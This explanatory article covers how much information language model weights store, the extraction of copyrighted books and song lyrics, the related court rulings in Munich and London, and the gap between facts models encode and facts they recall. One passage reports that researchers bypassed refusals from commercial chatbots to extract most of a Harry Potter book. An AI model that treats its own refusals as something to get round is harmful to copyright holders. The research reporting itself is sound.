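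Tan and colleagues found that models trained longer on random tokens stored more bits per parameter. Their model with 2.2 million parameters held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, slightly more than Morris and colleagues had measured. They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. On the same small model, these held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. They estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 10 MB of incompressible data, which matters to anyone who shares an adapter trained on private documents.

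Other set-ups give figures lower than 3.6, so that number does not apply to every network and every kind of data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter when small two-layer models memorized random labels. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits for a model that predicts time series and 1.0 for one that classifies images.

Doing more computation with the same weights doesn't seem to let them store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary models with models that run the same layers four times before producing an output. Both stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter, though the looped models were better at a task that required manipulating knowledge.

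In theory, the number of bits per parameter need not be fixed. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a model can memorize N labels with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But each parameter then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still about N bits. The total can hardly be lower, because there are 2^N ways to give N inputs yes-or-no labels, and each way needs a different setting of the weights.

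### A lower bound and an upper bound

All of these estimates depend on the model's output, and most use its output probabilities, which reveal far more than a reader of the model's text would notice. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, in some fine-tuning data. When an identifier appeared once in the data and the model trained on the data three times, the adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of it. That left a code length of about 22 bits, so someone who asked the model for the identifier would get it about once in 4 million samples.

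But the estimates miss any information that doesn't make the correct tokens more probable. Running a model and coding its predictions is only one way to read information from the weights, and another might recover more. The measured amount is therefore a lower bound on what the weights contain.

Like the encrypted file, a model can contain information that no one can use without the key. Tan and colleagues' small model memorized more than 8 million bits of random sequences. If someone scrambled its vocabulary, so that each token received the probability meant for another, its measured memorization would fall to zero, but a list of about 20,000 bits would reverse the scrambling. Refusal training could likewise reduce the measured memorization of a phone number to zero, whether or not the number is still in the weights.

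Less contrived models also have this problem. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gives ordinary text a higher probability than random text, so it initially needed 1,068 bits for a random sequence that a uniform guess would encode in 704. An adapter had to remove the extra 364 bits before Tan and colleagues counted anything as stored. They acknowledge that this method ignores sequences an adapter has only partly learned.

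In another of their experiments, the output layer limited the result. They attached an adapter to an untrained network whose fixed output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%, and measured 0.71 bits per parameter. When they trained an adapter together with one extra number that rescaled the output, they measured 3.23. A low measurement can therefore reflect a restriction on the output instead of a shortage of room in the weights. This doesn't show that the original adapter contained the missing bits, because training may never have put them there.

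*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes that existing capacity results for looped models concern only the output after the final loop. It uses probes to find out when facts become readable inside the model.

A model's weights can't hold more information than their storage size. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) explains that a model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings, so the weights can encode at most that many different sets of facts. A weight with only three possible values can hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trains models with such weights, among others, on data containing 2.25 bits per parameter, which is more than three-valued weights can hold.

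For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the upper bound is 16 GB. The gap of more than 12 GB between this and the estimate of 3.6 GB is not evidence of hidden content, because a network's weights take up just as much space before training, when they are random numbers and contain nothing about any text. Compressing the file doesn't distinguish stored text from noise, because random numbers don't compress and trained weights may barely compress either. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the weights of one trained model only to 92.2% of their original size.

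Much of the weights' precision also seems unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights from 16 bits to 8, and the models kept their capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so the discarded digits added almost nothing to the facts the researchers could measure. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. This test also relies on output probabilities, so it can't prove that the digits dropped in the 8-bit rounding held no information. Someone could deliberately write a file into the last few digits of the weights while barely changing the model's answers, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would do anything similar.

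Sometimes we can show that most of a model's storage space contains no information about the training text. Finzi and colleagues describe a code that reproduces both the training data and the final weights. The receiver starts from the same initial network as the sender, decodes each batch of data using the current model, then trains on that batch, and ends with the sender's weights. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on a single 1 MB book. The weights fill 16 GB, but anyone with the book, the training program and the starting values can rebuild them exactly, so they can't contain more than 1 MB of information about the book. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, this argument gives no tighter limit than the size of the weight file. The gap between the bounds is not evidence for or against hidden content.

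## Extracting training text, and whether a model contains a copy

The usual way to find out whether a model's weights contain a particular passage of its training data, such as the first page of a novel, is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage exactly or almost exactly. We can't learn this from an estimate of how many bits the weights hold. Judges have also taken an interest in extraction, because some have to decide whether a company that distributes a model is also distributing copies of books, songs or pictures.

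### From a yes-or-no test to a probability

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of training text and uses the first 50, the prefix, as a prompt. The software picks the most probable token at each step. The extraction succeeds if the output exactly matches the other 50 tokens, the suffix. This test can miss a passage that would appear in one of every three random samples on average, because the match fails if a single wrong token is slightly more probable than the right one.

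Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use a probabilistic version of the test, which Hayes and colleagues introduced. They calculate the probability of the exact suffix given the prefix:

p = the product, over the 50 tokens of the suffix, of each token's probability given all the tokens before it

The researcher can calculate p without sampling, by running the model once over all 100 tokens and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the 50 tokens in question. The product is small unless almost every probability is close to 1. For example, if the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, p is only about 0.5%.

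The chance that the suffix turns up at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a passage with p = 0.001, the chance of producing it at least once is 0.1% with one sample, 63% with 1,000 samples, and 95% with about 3,000. Someone who samples once per passage will therefore report a much lower extraction rate than someone who samples 3,000 times from the same model and text. An extraction rate means little unless we know how many attempts the researchers allowed. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.001, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

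### What the weights supply and what the prompt supplies

The probability a model assigns to a passage also determines the passage's code length. A 50-token passage with p = 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to encode under the model. Suppose that a similar model never trained on the passage needs 3 bits per token, or 150 bits in all. The first model's weights then supply about 143 bits that general knowledge of English does not. Morris and colleagues use the same comparison with a reference model to measure unintended memorization.

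If p is instead one in a million, the code length is about 20 bits and the weights still supply 130 bits, but the passage doesn't count as extracted under Cooper and colleagues' threshold.

A sceptic might object that a user can make a model output almost any string. The easiest way is to type the string and ask the model to repeat it. A patient user may also find a prompt, perhaps a meaningless one, that produces a chosen sentence without quoting it. If every such output showed that the model's weights contained the text, they would contain texts that nobody had yet written.

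The reply is the one that Kolmogorov's definition gives to a program with *Hamlet* in its own code, which is to count the length of the readout procedure. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues turned this into a test called the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = tokens in the passage ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it

Under one definition, a model has memorized a passage if the ratio of the passage's length to the length of the shortest prompt that produces it is greater than 1. If the shortest prompt is 5 tokens long and the passage is 50, the ratio is 10. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a passage has to quote it, so the prompt is longer than the passage and gives a ratio below 1. The shortest prompt is difficult to find, and a researcher who fails to find it will underestimate the ratio.

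The ratio can also overstate what the weights supply, because it counts tokens rather than bits. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token of a meaningless prompt can carry 16 bits, while a token of ordinary English carries about 3 in the example above. Ten meaningless tokens could therefore carry 160 bits. That might be enough to make a model that had learned English produce a 50-token passage of 150 bits, even if it had never trained on that passage. The ratio would be 5, although most of the information came from the person who searched for the prompt. To check for this, researchers can run the same search on text written after the model was trained and see whether it finds equally short prompts.

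When text is easy to guess, a model that produces it from a short prompt or gives it a high probability is little evidence that the weights contain a copy. Given "January, February, March", any decent model will continue with April. A publisher's copyright notice is nearly as predictable. If a model that never trained on a particular book needs 8 bits to encode the book's copyright notice, and a model that did train on it needs 6.6, then the second model's weights supply about 1.4 bits about the notice that could have come from the book.

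### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Most earlier studies sampled random passages from a large body of training text and reported the average share they could extract. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how much of a particular book a particular model had memorized. They used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked 100 of its books at random and chose another 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models with published weights.

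For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens at the start, calculated p for its second half, moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, has about 27,000 such windows. The overlap matters because one surprising word in a suffix can bring p close to zero, but in later windows that word is in the prefix, where it no longer lowers p. They then calculated each book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that fell within at least one suffix that passed the threshold.

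Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. That average hides enormous differences. At the same threshold, coverage was about 96% for the first Harry Potter book, and George Orwell's *1984* was covered from beginning to end. For most of the 200 books it was below 2%. The table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows coverage at stricter thresholds:

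| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

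Meta and the developers of Pythia trained all three models on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine whether a model memorizes it. Model size and training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more of Harry Potter than Llama 1 65B, which is about the same size. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Repetition in the training data probably explains some of the differences between books. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

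### Checking that the text was not guessed

To see whether text might pass the 0.1% threshold by chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed. Of the roughly 62,000 other windows, the most predictable had a p of about one in 10 quadrillion, even with long prefixes.

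That is a code length of at least about 50 bits, compared with 10 bits for a passage that just reaches the threshold. If this novel is typical, the code for a passage that barely counts as extracted is about 40 bits shorter than the code for the easiest passage to guess in a whole book, and for most passages the difference will be much larger. The threshold seems strict enough to exclude lucky guesses, and Cooper and colleagues say they could have set it lower.

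They also ran the test on Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* passed the threshold. One quotes the King James Bible and another quotes Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 very probably learned these passages from other sources. A successful extraction therefore shows that the weights contain the passage, but not which document it came from.

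### A whole book from its first few words

A sceptic could still object that these tests give the model half of every passage. To recover a novel this way, a reader would already need to have most of it and, for the less probable suffixes, would have to pick the right text out of a thousand attempts. Cooper and colleagues concede that nobody would realistically copy a book like this.

So the researchers tried to generate the entire first Harry Potter book in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" (six tokens) and used a standard search method that looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling. The model then continued from its own output. It tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program added the next chapter heading, which was the only other help it received. The result was a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity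 score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics.

Here the prompt is too short to explain the output. Six tokens carry at most about 100 bits, and the chapter headings and choice of settings add little. A book of this length has about 100,000 tokens, so at 3 bits each, a model that knew only English would need about 300,000 bits to encode it. Almost all of that information must have come from the weights. The opening words roughly served to identify the book, and picking one out of the nearly 200,000 in Books3 takes only about 18 bits.

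This was the most extreme case they found, and most of the books they tested are nowhere near as easy to regenerate.

### Extraction from commercial systems

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so outsiders can't calculate p. The companies may also filter what users send and receive. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Companies have since released much newer models.

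The researchers gave each system the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more until the system refused, it reached an ending, or their budget ran out. Then they measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches, excluding short matches because they might be coincidences.

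In response to a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused. After the researchers bypassed these refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

These figures show that whole books can be extracted from systems with safeguards, at least for some books. Claude produced at least 94% of each of four books, two still in copyright and two in the public domain. But most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%. The figures can't be used to rank the four models by how much their weights contain. The researchers warn against such comparisons, since they used different settings for each system, chose those that worked best and reported a single run. The figures also aren't directly comparable with coverage in the earlier study, which adds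 up short passages that were each extracted using a correct prefix.

### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 corresponds to part of the first chapter. The system then refused to continue, so we can't tell whether the model had memorized the other chapters too or only the opening.

Extraction can also fail because the prompt is too short. With 50-token prefixes, Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of about 12.5% for *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B. With 800-token prefixes and the same weights, coverage rose to nearly 80%. The extra text contained none of the suffix text, except where the novel repeats itself, and it had no such effect on the novel from 2025. So the weights contained a good deal of *Beloved* that the shorter prompts had not extracted.

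Longer prefixes don't recover everything. Part of Coates's book, from about character 75,000 to character 120,000, stayed below the threshold at every length they tried, and coverage of several books levelled off as prefixes grew. This makes it less likely that a slightly longer prompt would reveal the rest, but it doesn't rule out some other method. The way of picking tokens also matters. Cooper and colleagues later found that when they searched for the most probable continuation, their first attempt often extracted a passage with a p of about 0.1%.

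Exact matching also gives a score of zero to a model that retells a chapter with every event in the right order but in different words. A model would also score zero on the Oasis article if it put the date before the name of the club, even though its weights would contain the fact.

To test whether a passage is absent from a model, a researcher could train a second model on the same data without the passage. If both models need 150 bits to encode the passage after a given prefix, that is good evidence that training on it did not make its wording more predictable after that prefix. The first model could still contain information about the passage that only a different readout could use, just as encrypted text is readable only with its secret key. The most convincing evidence of absence usually comes from outside the model, for example evidence that the author wrote the passage after training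 ended.

### When the law calls something a copy

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts. Storing the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk in a model's weights therefore doesn't infringe copyright, even if the sentences in an article reporting it are protected. The legal dispute is over whether weights that can reproduce protected wording, pictures or music are themselves a copy, or whether a copy exists only once a user generates one.

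Whether a model contains a copy matters a great deal when its weights are published. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of Harry Potter, everyone who downloads the model receives a copy of the book. Cooper and colleagues counted 105,029 downloads of the model from one website in May 2025. American courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed. A company could still argue fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

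American law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", either directly or with the help of a machine. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that weights can meet this definition. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Imitating an author's style or learning a few stock phrases doesn't alone count as memorization.

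The definition allows any method of reconstruction. Text counts whether a chatbot produces it in answer to a simple question or a specialist with access to the weights spends a month recovering it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reason that text extracted from a model must have been in its parameters because it could not have been anywhere else. That is convincing for a book generated from a six-token prompt, but in other cases some of the text could have come from the prompt, or from the choices of a person who tried thousands of prompts and already knew what to look for. Their definition therefore needs a way to account for these other sources, which the compression ratio is an attempt to provide.

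### The objection that extraction is not like opening a file

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that weights carry information about training data but deny that this makes the weights a copy. They point out that an encrypted PDF contains just as much information as an ordinary one, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy of anything. In their view, courts dealing with earlier technologies cared more about whether people could retrieve the information than about whether it was present.

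Their examples of an ordinary readout procedure are a PDF reader and a music player, which work the same way for every file and need no prior information about the document or song. They say that extraction is unreliable and depends on the intentions and prior knowledge of the person doing it. They note that Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from the book. A skilled technician can sometimes recover a deleted file from a hard drive, and extraction tests don't distinguish that drive from one on which the file is intact. Researchers have also reconstructed pictures from brain scans of people who were looking at them, but few of us would conclude that a brain contains a copy of the picture.

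They add that somebody has to decide to make the copy. An American court held that subscribers to a cable company's remote recording service made the recordings themselves, because they chose the programmes and pressed the button. By analogy, a person who works hard to get a novel out of a model may be the one who copies it.

These are good reasons not to equate Cooper and colleagues' sliding-window results with opening a file, but they are much less persuasive for the extraction of the whole Harry Potter book. Generating text is the ordinary use of a language model, the search method is a standard one, and the prompt contained only the book's first few words. Apart from the chapter headings, the program that ran the model was no more specific to Harry Potter than a PDF reader is. A user does have to identify the book, but someone with thousands of songs on a music player also has to choose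 a title. The encryption comparison doesn't fit this case well either, because the "key" is just the opening words of the book.

Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain copies. Some simple programs classify new examples by comparing them with stored training examples, so the training data is literally part of the model. For larger models, they would like theorists to define an extraction procedure that works the same way whatever the content, as a PDF reader does, and would show when a model contains a copy. Until then, they recommend judging what a model outputs. One advantage of this approach is that it covers outputs that infringe copyright without reproducing a memorized passage or picture. For example, an image model may draw Super Mario in a pose that appears nowhere in its training data, but copyright still protects the character.

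Cooper and colleagues agree that the effort needed to extract text should affect who is liable. They think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker if a user has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one infringing passage. The two papers differ mainly on whether that effort is also relevant to what the weights contain.

### The rulings in Munich

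In November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court reasoned that they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that the parameters only represent probabilities, because a work can be fixed in a form that people can perceive only with technical help.

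This court treated a short question typed into a chatbot as the ordinary readout. That avoids much of Haviv and colleagues' objection, because someone who asks for the lyrics of a named song supplies hardly any of them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Ahmed and colleagues report that an appeal was pending in early 2026.

In 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the ruling forbids Suno to produce close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission. The court found several infringements, including reproduction through memorization in the model. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, the court reasoned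 that because people can get the songs back out of the model, it copies them. The court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which loses some of the original's detail in compression.

Haviv and colleagues also discuss MP3 files, but contrast them with models. Both sides can agree that an MP3 file contains no sound and that a program has to turn its numbers into music. They disagree about whether running a model with a suitable prompt is close enough to playing a file. The comparison with compression works well when a short prompt reliably reproduces most of a song, but badly when the song appears in one of 100,000 samples, because someone who didn't already know the song couldn't tell which sample was right.

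### The ruling in London

A week before the OpenAI decision, an English judge reached a very different result in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), a case about the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, had complained about both the training and the outputs. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom, and the output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

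Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model, into the United Kingdom. Under the provision Getty relied on, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that because training involves copying pictures, making the weights there would have been an infringement, whether or not they retained any of the pictures. It did not argue that Stable Diffusion stores copies of its photographs.

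Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. She accepted that an intangible thing, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

The court reached this conclusion without considering what someone could extract from Stable Diffusion, because both sides accepted that the model stored no copies. It did examine generated images for another part of the case, in which Getty won a limited victory over outputs that bore its watermarks. The judge rejected Stability's argument that any use of the trade marks was by its customers, and found that only Stability had meaningful control over whether the watermarks appeared. This finding fits poorly with the view that the user is the one who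 acts, although trade mark law and copyright law apply different tests.

The London and Munich courts therefore contradict each other less than it seems. The Munich court had lyrics that the model produced in reply to simple questions, while the London court had an agreed statement that nothing was stored. The London judge's description of the weights as the product of patterns learned in training can't settle whether other models contain copies. It also fits the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, where one of those patterns is the text of Harry Potter.

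In December 2025, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expected the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy and, if so, whether the High Court was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

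If Getty's reading of the law is correct, how the weights were made is enough to make them an infringing copy, and what they contain hardly matters. If an infringing copy has to contain the work, each claimant may need evidence about a particular work and a particular model. Cooper and colleagues think this is a serious obstacle to American class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many authors. For example, Kadrey and Coates both appear in the litigation against Meta, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

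## Facts that models store but fail to recall

Extraction tests measure whether a model can continue a text. Most users instead ask questions, and they rarely word them like the article from which the model learned the answer. Researchers therefore distinguish encoding, which is having a fact stored in the weights, from recall, which is producing it when asked in varied ways. Two sets of experiments from 2023 showed how poorly a model can recall facts it has encoded.

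### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

For facts written with the description first, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question supplied the description, but it gave the right description 0.1% of the time when the question supplied the name. For facts written with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in the other. Training it on further facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

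Training could have made the right name more probable without making it the most probable, so the researchers compared its probability with that of a name picked at random from the training set. They found no detectable difference. Training on a fact in one order had not measurably reduced the number of bits needed to encode it in the other.

Yet the weights contained information that could answer many of the reversed questions. Someone with a list of the invented names could give the model each name in turn and see which one made the description most probable. This is like reading through a phone book to find whose number it is, and the model doesn't run this search when it answers a question.

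Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

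When the prompt contained a fact in one order, the models could correctly answer a question that reversed it. The likely cause of their failure to reverse facts learned in training is that pretraining works in one direction. Training on a sentence that names Cruise and then his mother makes her name more probable after his, but does not make his name more probable after hers.

Changing how models are trained reduces the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

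### Texts memorized without usable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may fail to recall a fact even when the question presents the facts in the same order as the text. They had used their invented biographies to study recall before they measured capacity. Each of 100,000 people had one six-sentence biography, which always gave the facts in the same order: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. After pretraining a model on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

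*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts these biographies for its own experiments. One advantage it describes is that no fact in its version follows from any other, so a model can't work out an answer that it hasn't stored.

The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy when it processed one. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people correctly. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the text solved the problem. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

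To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier did little better than chance at predicting the employer until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model seemed to have learned something like "someone born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works for Meta" rather than "Anya Forger works for Meta".

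A question that gives only Anya's name therefore lacks most of what the model needs. The birth date results fit this explanation well. The date always came directly after the name, and it was the only kind of fact the model could recall moderately often, in about a third of cases.

When the training data included five varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text. If the order of the facts keeps changing, only the person's name reliably comes before the employer, so training favours a link between the name and the employer.

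We could still get Anya's employer out of the model trained on single biographies by typing in the first four sentences of hers, but we would already need to know her birth date, birthplace, university and subject. Asking the model directly fails, even after thousands of examples have taught it how to answer such questions.

Real training text is less uniform, and the experiments suggest two reasons why models recall as much as they do. When some people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one. Models did much better when their pretraining text included questions and answers as well as biographies. With one biography per person, this raised accuracy to 86.6% on people the model had seen no questions about.

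### Encoding and recall in thirteen models

Calderon and colleagues measured the gap between the facts that models encode and those they recall by testing 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. One of the facts was that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

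The encoding test gives the model the opening of the article, typically about 100 words, and stops just before the answer. In one version the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question added to the same text. Each model responds eight times to each version. A model counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct in at least one version.

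The knowledge test has four questions, which the model answers without seeing the article. Two ask for the bassist of Love and Money, and two ask which band Paterson formed. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other uses everyday language. The model is counted as knowing the fact only if more than half of its responses to each question are correct.

The researchers ran the knowledge test both with reasoning, where the model writes intermediate text before its answer, and without it. The table gives the results for five models as percentages of the facts.

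| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Increasing model size improved encoding more than recall. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known rose from 13% to 32%.

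Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, and as knowing it only if it passes all four of another set. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. The knowledge tests, unlike the encoding tests, also include reversed questions. On the two questions that run in the same direction as the article, GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it encoded. The remaining 17% is about half the shortfall on the full test.

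### Whether the context gives the answer away

A hundred words of an article may contain enough hints for a model to work out the answer. The model could then pass the encoding test without having stored the fact, and its failure on the plain question would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a failure of recall.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a language model to select answers that a reader couldn't guess from the context, and by not allowing reasoning in the encoding test. They also gave the same contexts to a small model, Gemma 3 1B, which encoded only 14% of the facts, so the contexts don't simply give the answers away. This comparison is limited evidence, because larger models are better at both guessing and storing facts.

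The results with reasoning are better evidence. Among the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts that it did not encode. The models answered these questions without seeing the article. If models passed the encoding test mostly because of hints in the article, passing it shouldn't predict so well which questions they can answer without the article.

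The difference could have other causes. A model that has stored one fact about a band has probably stored others, which may help it work out the answer. A more direct check would be to give the models articles about events after their training ended, much as Cooper and colleagues did with novels from 2025. Any correct answers would have to be guesses. For now, the 95–98% probably includes some good guesses but mostly reflects stored facts. The figure also applies only to Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text, and models may have stored far fewer facts from obscure sources.

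### Rare facts and reversed questions

In a model the size of Gemini 3 Pro, the obscurity of a subject mainly affects whether the model recalls facts about it, rather than whether it stores them. Researchers have long known that models answer badly on obscure subjects, but usually assumed that the models had not stored the facts. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. In the smaller Gemma models, obscurity affected encoding much more.

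This result fits the biography experiment. A popular band appears in many articles, with its facts in different orders and wordings, while an obscure one may have a single page that other websites copy. Page visits only roughly track how often a fact appears in training text, so the real effect of rarity may be larger.

Almost all the models also did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Rewording a question without reversing it made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons. Calderon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions, so this result need not conflict with the biography experiments, where Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording in the training text mattered a great deal.

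When given four options, the 13 models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and nine did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, the models could also be using only the direction they learned. If Oasis is among the options, a model can go from the band's name to its first gig and check whether the club matches. A correct choice therefore shows that the weights contain the fact, but not that they link the club to the band in a form that would help with an open question.

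### What reasoning contributes

Reasoning helps models answer questions such as where Oasis first played, which is odd because the answer takes no working out. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning may make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it may help the model recall a fact it has stored.

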